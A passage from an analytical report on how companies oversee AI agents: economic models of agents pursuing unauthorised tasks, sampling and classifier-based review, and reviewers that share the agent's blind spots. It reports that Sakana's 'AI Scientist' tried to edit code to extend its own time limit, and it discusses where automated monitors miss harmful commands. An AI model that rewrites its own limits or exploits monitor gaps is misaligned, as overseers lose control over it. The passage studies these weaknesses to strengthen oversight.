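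In Pinter's numerical example, which uses illustrative parameters, companies buy enough verification to cut the agent's weight on the unauthorised task by 56%, but the agents still divert 37% of their capacity. He also asked four language models for plausible parameter values for the basic version without verification. Their central answers implied fairly little diversion, but this is closer to an opinion survey than to a measurement.

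Pinter's result differs from that of Catalini and colleagues mainly because he lets wages adjust when every company verifies more. It is a useful warning against assuming that more checking is always better, but the model applies to few of the cases in the table. Pinter's agents deliberately pursue something their owners do not want, whereas Citigroup's trader typed a number into the wrong field and Waymo's remote assistant misread a picture of a bus. Verification in the model also does not weaken with fatigue, which makes it more like an automated reviewer than a person answering prompts. The model therefore cannot explain why people stopped reading the prompts.

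### Oversight that changes form

Many of the companies in the table replaced one check with another, an option that both sides of this argument tend to overlook when they treat a check as something a company either keeps or removes. Stockbrokers replaced clerks with software limits, Waymo replaced a driver with remote advice and crash records, and Anthropic replaced most prompts with a classifier. Utah's plan for Doctronic would replace review of every case with review of monthly samples.

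According to Passi and Singh, people can oversee an agent by setting its task and permissions before it starts, monitoring it while it runs, and auditing what it did afterwards. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to share this work with users. In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles for managing agents, and human oversight is only one of them. Others include giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

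Catalini and colleagues expect a similar shift, because the number of agents can grow much faster than the number of experts. Companies will have to check only a sample of the work and rely on automated tests. People will set the goal at the start and take responsibility for the result at the end, while machines do everything in between.

This view explains more of the cases in the table than the others do, but it explains some badly. California brought back the old kind of oversight for Cruise, with a person in the driver's seat, rather than asking for a new kind. PACCAR did something similar with Aurora. The FDA insisted on an anaesthetist even though Sedasys already had automatic limits, alarms and a trained member of staff watching the patient. People who doubt a machine often want a person present. This view also fits Mercedes poorly, because its newer system requires far more human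 attention than the one it replaced.

A new form of oversight may be worse than the old one. Sampling, for instance, finds common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals a month in its final phase and one in 100 is harmful. A doctor who reviews 5% of them has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten harmful renewals that month, and reviewing 10% raises the chance to 65%. Patients whose harmful renewals aren't reviewed still get the medicine. If the problem continues, the doctor will probably discover it within a few months, so sampling suits mistakes that are frequent or slow to cause harm.

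Automatic limits have a different weakness if the agent can change them. Passi and Singh describe a test of "AI Scientist", Sakana AI's system for automating research. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A trading algorithm cannot normally rewrite its broker's credit limit, but a coding agent edits code, and its limits are also written in code. Its developers have to keep those limits where the agent cannot reach them.

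### Reviewers with the same blind spots

The most serious objection to automated review is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. Catalini and colleagues argue that companies will be tempted to use AI to check AI because it costs much less than an expert. If both models learned from similar data, the reviewer may miss the agent's plausible mistakes. The company would then record more actions as checked while becoming less safe. Catalini and colleagues include a penalty for this in their equations, but they assume it is large and do not measure it.

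Bengio and colleagues warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI systems internally, including in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. OpenAI's Auto-review is close to this arrangement, since a second Codex agent reviews the first.

Anthropic's test with 1,053 people, though designed for another purpose, offers some evidence on how human and classifier errors overlap. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. The human testers refused six of those, or 5%, compared with 14% of all the commands. If people and the classifier had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands the classifier missed were therefore harder than usual for people to catch, so adding a human reviewer helped less than the testers' overall refusal rate would suggest.

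Shared blind spots are therefore not unique to pairs of AI systems. But the test cannot show whether the agent and the classifier share them, because the agent did not choose the dangerous commands itself. In Anthropic's earlier sample of 52 cases in which the agent really had exceeded its instructions, the classifier missed 17%, compared with 11% of the inserted commands. Shared weaknesses would produce a difference in this direction, but the sample is too small to establish one, and Anthropic had changed the classifier between the two tests.

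Developers can make such errors less likely to coincide. A reviewer from another developer might have different weaknesses, and a fixed limit on which files the agent can reach does not depend on a model's judgement. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier, but this is not enough if both models misjudge the same command. Researchers could measure how much a different reviewer helps by collecting harmful actions that agents chose by themselves and comparing how many each kind of reviewer catches.
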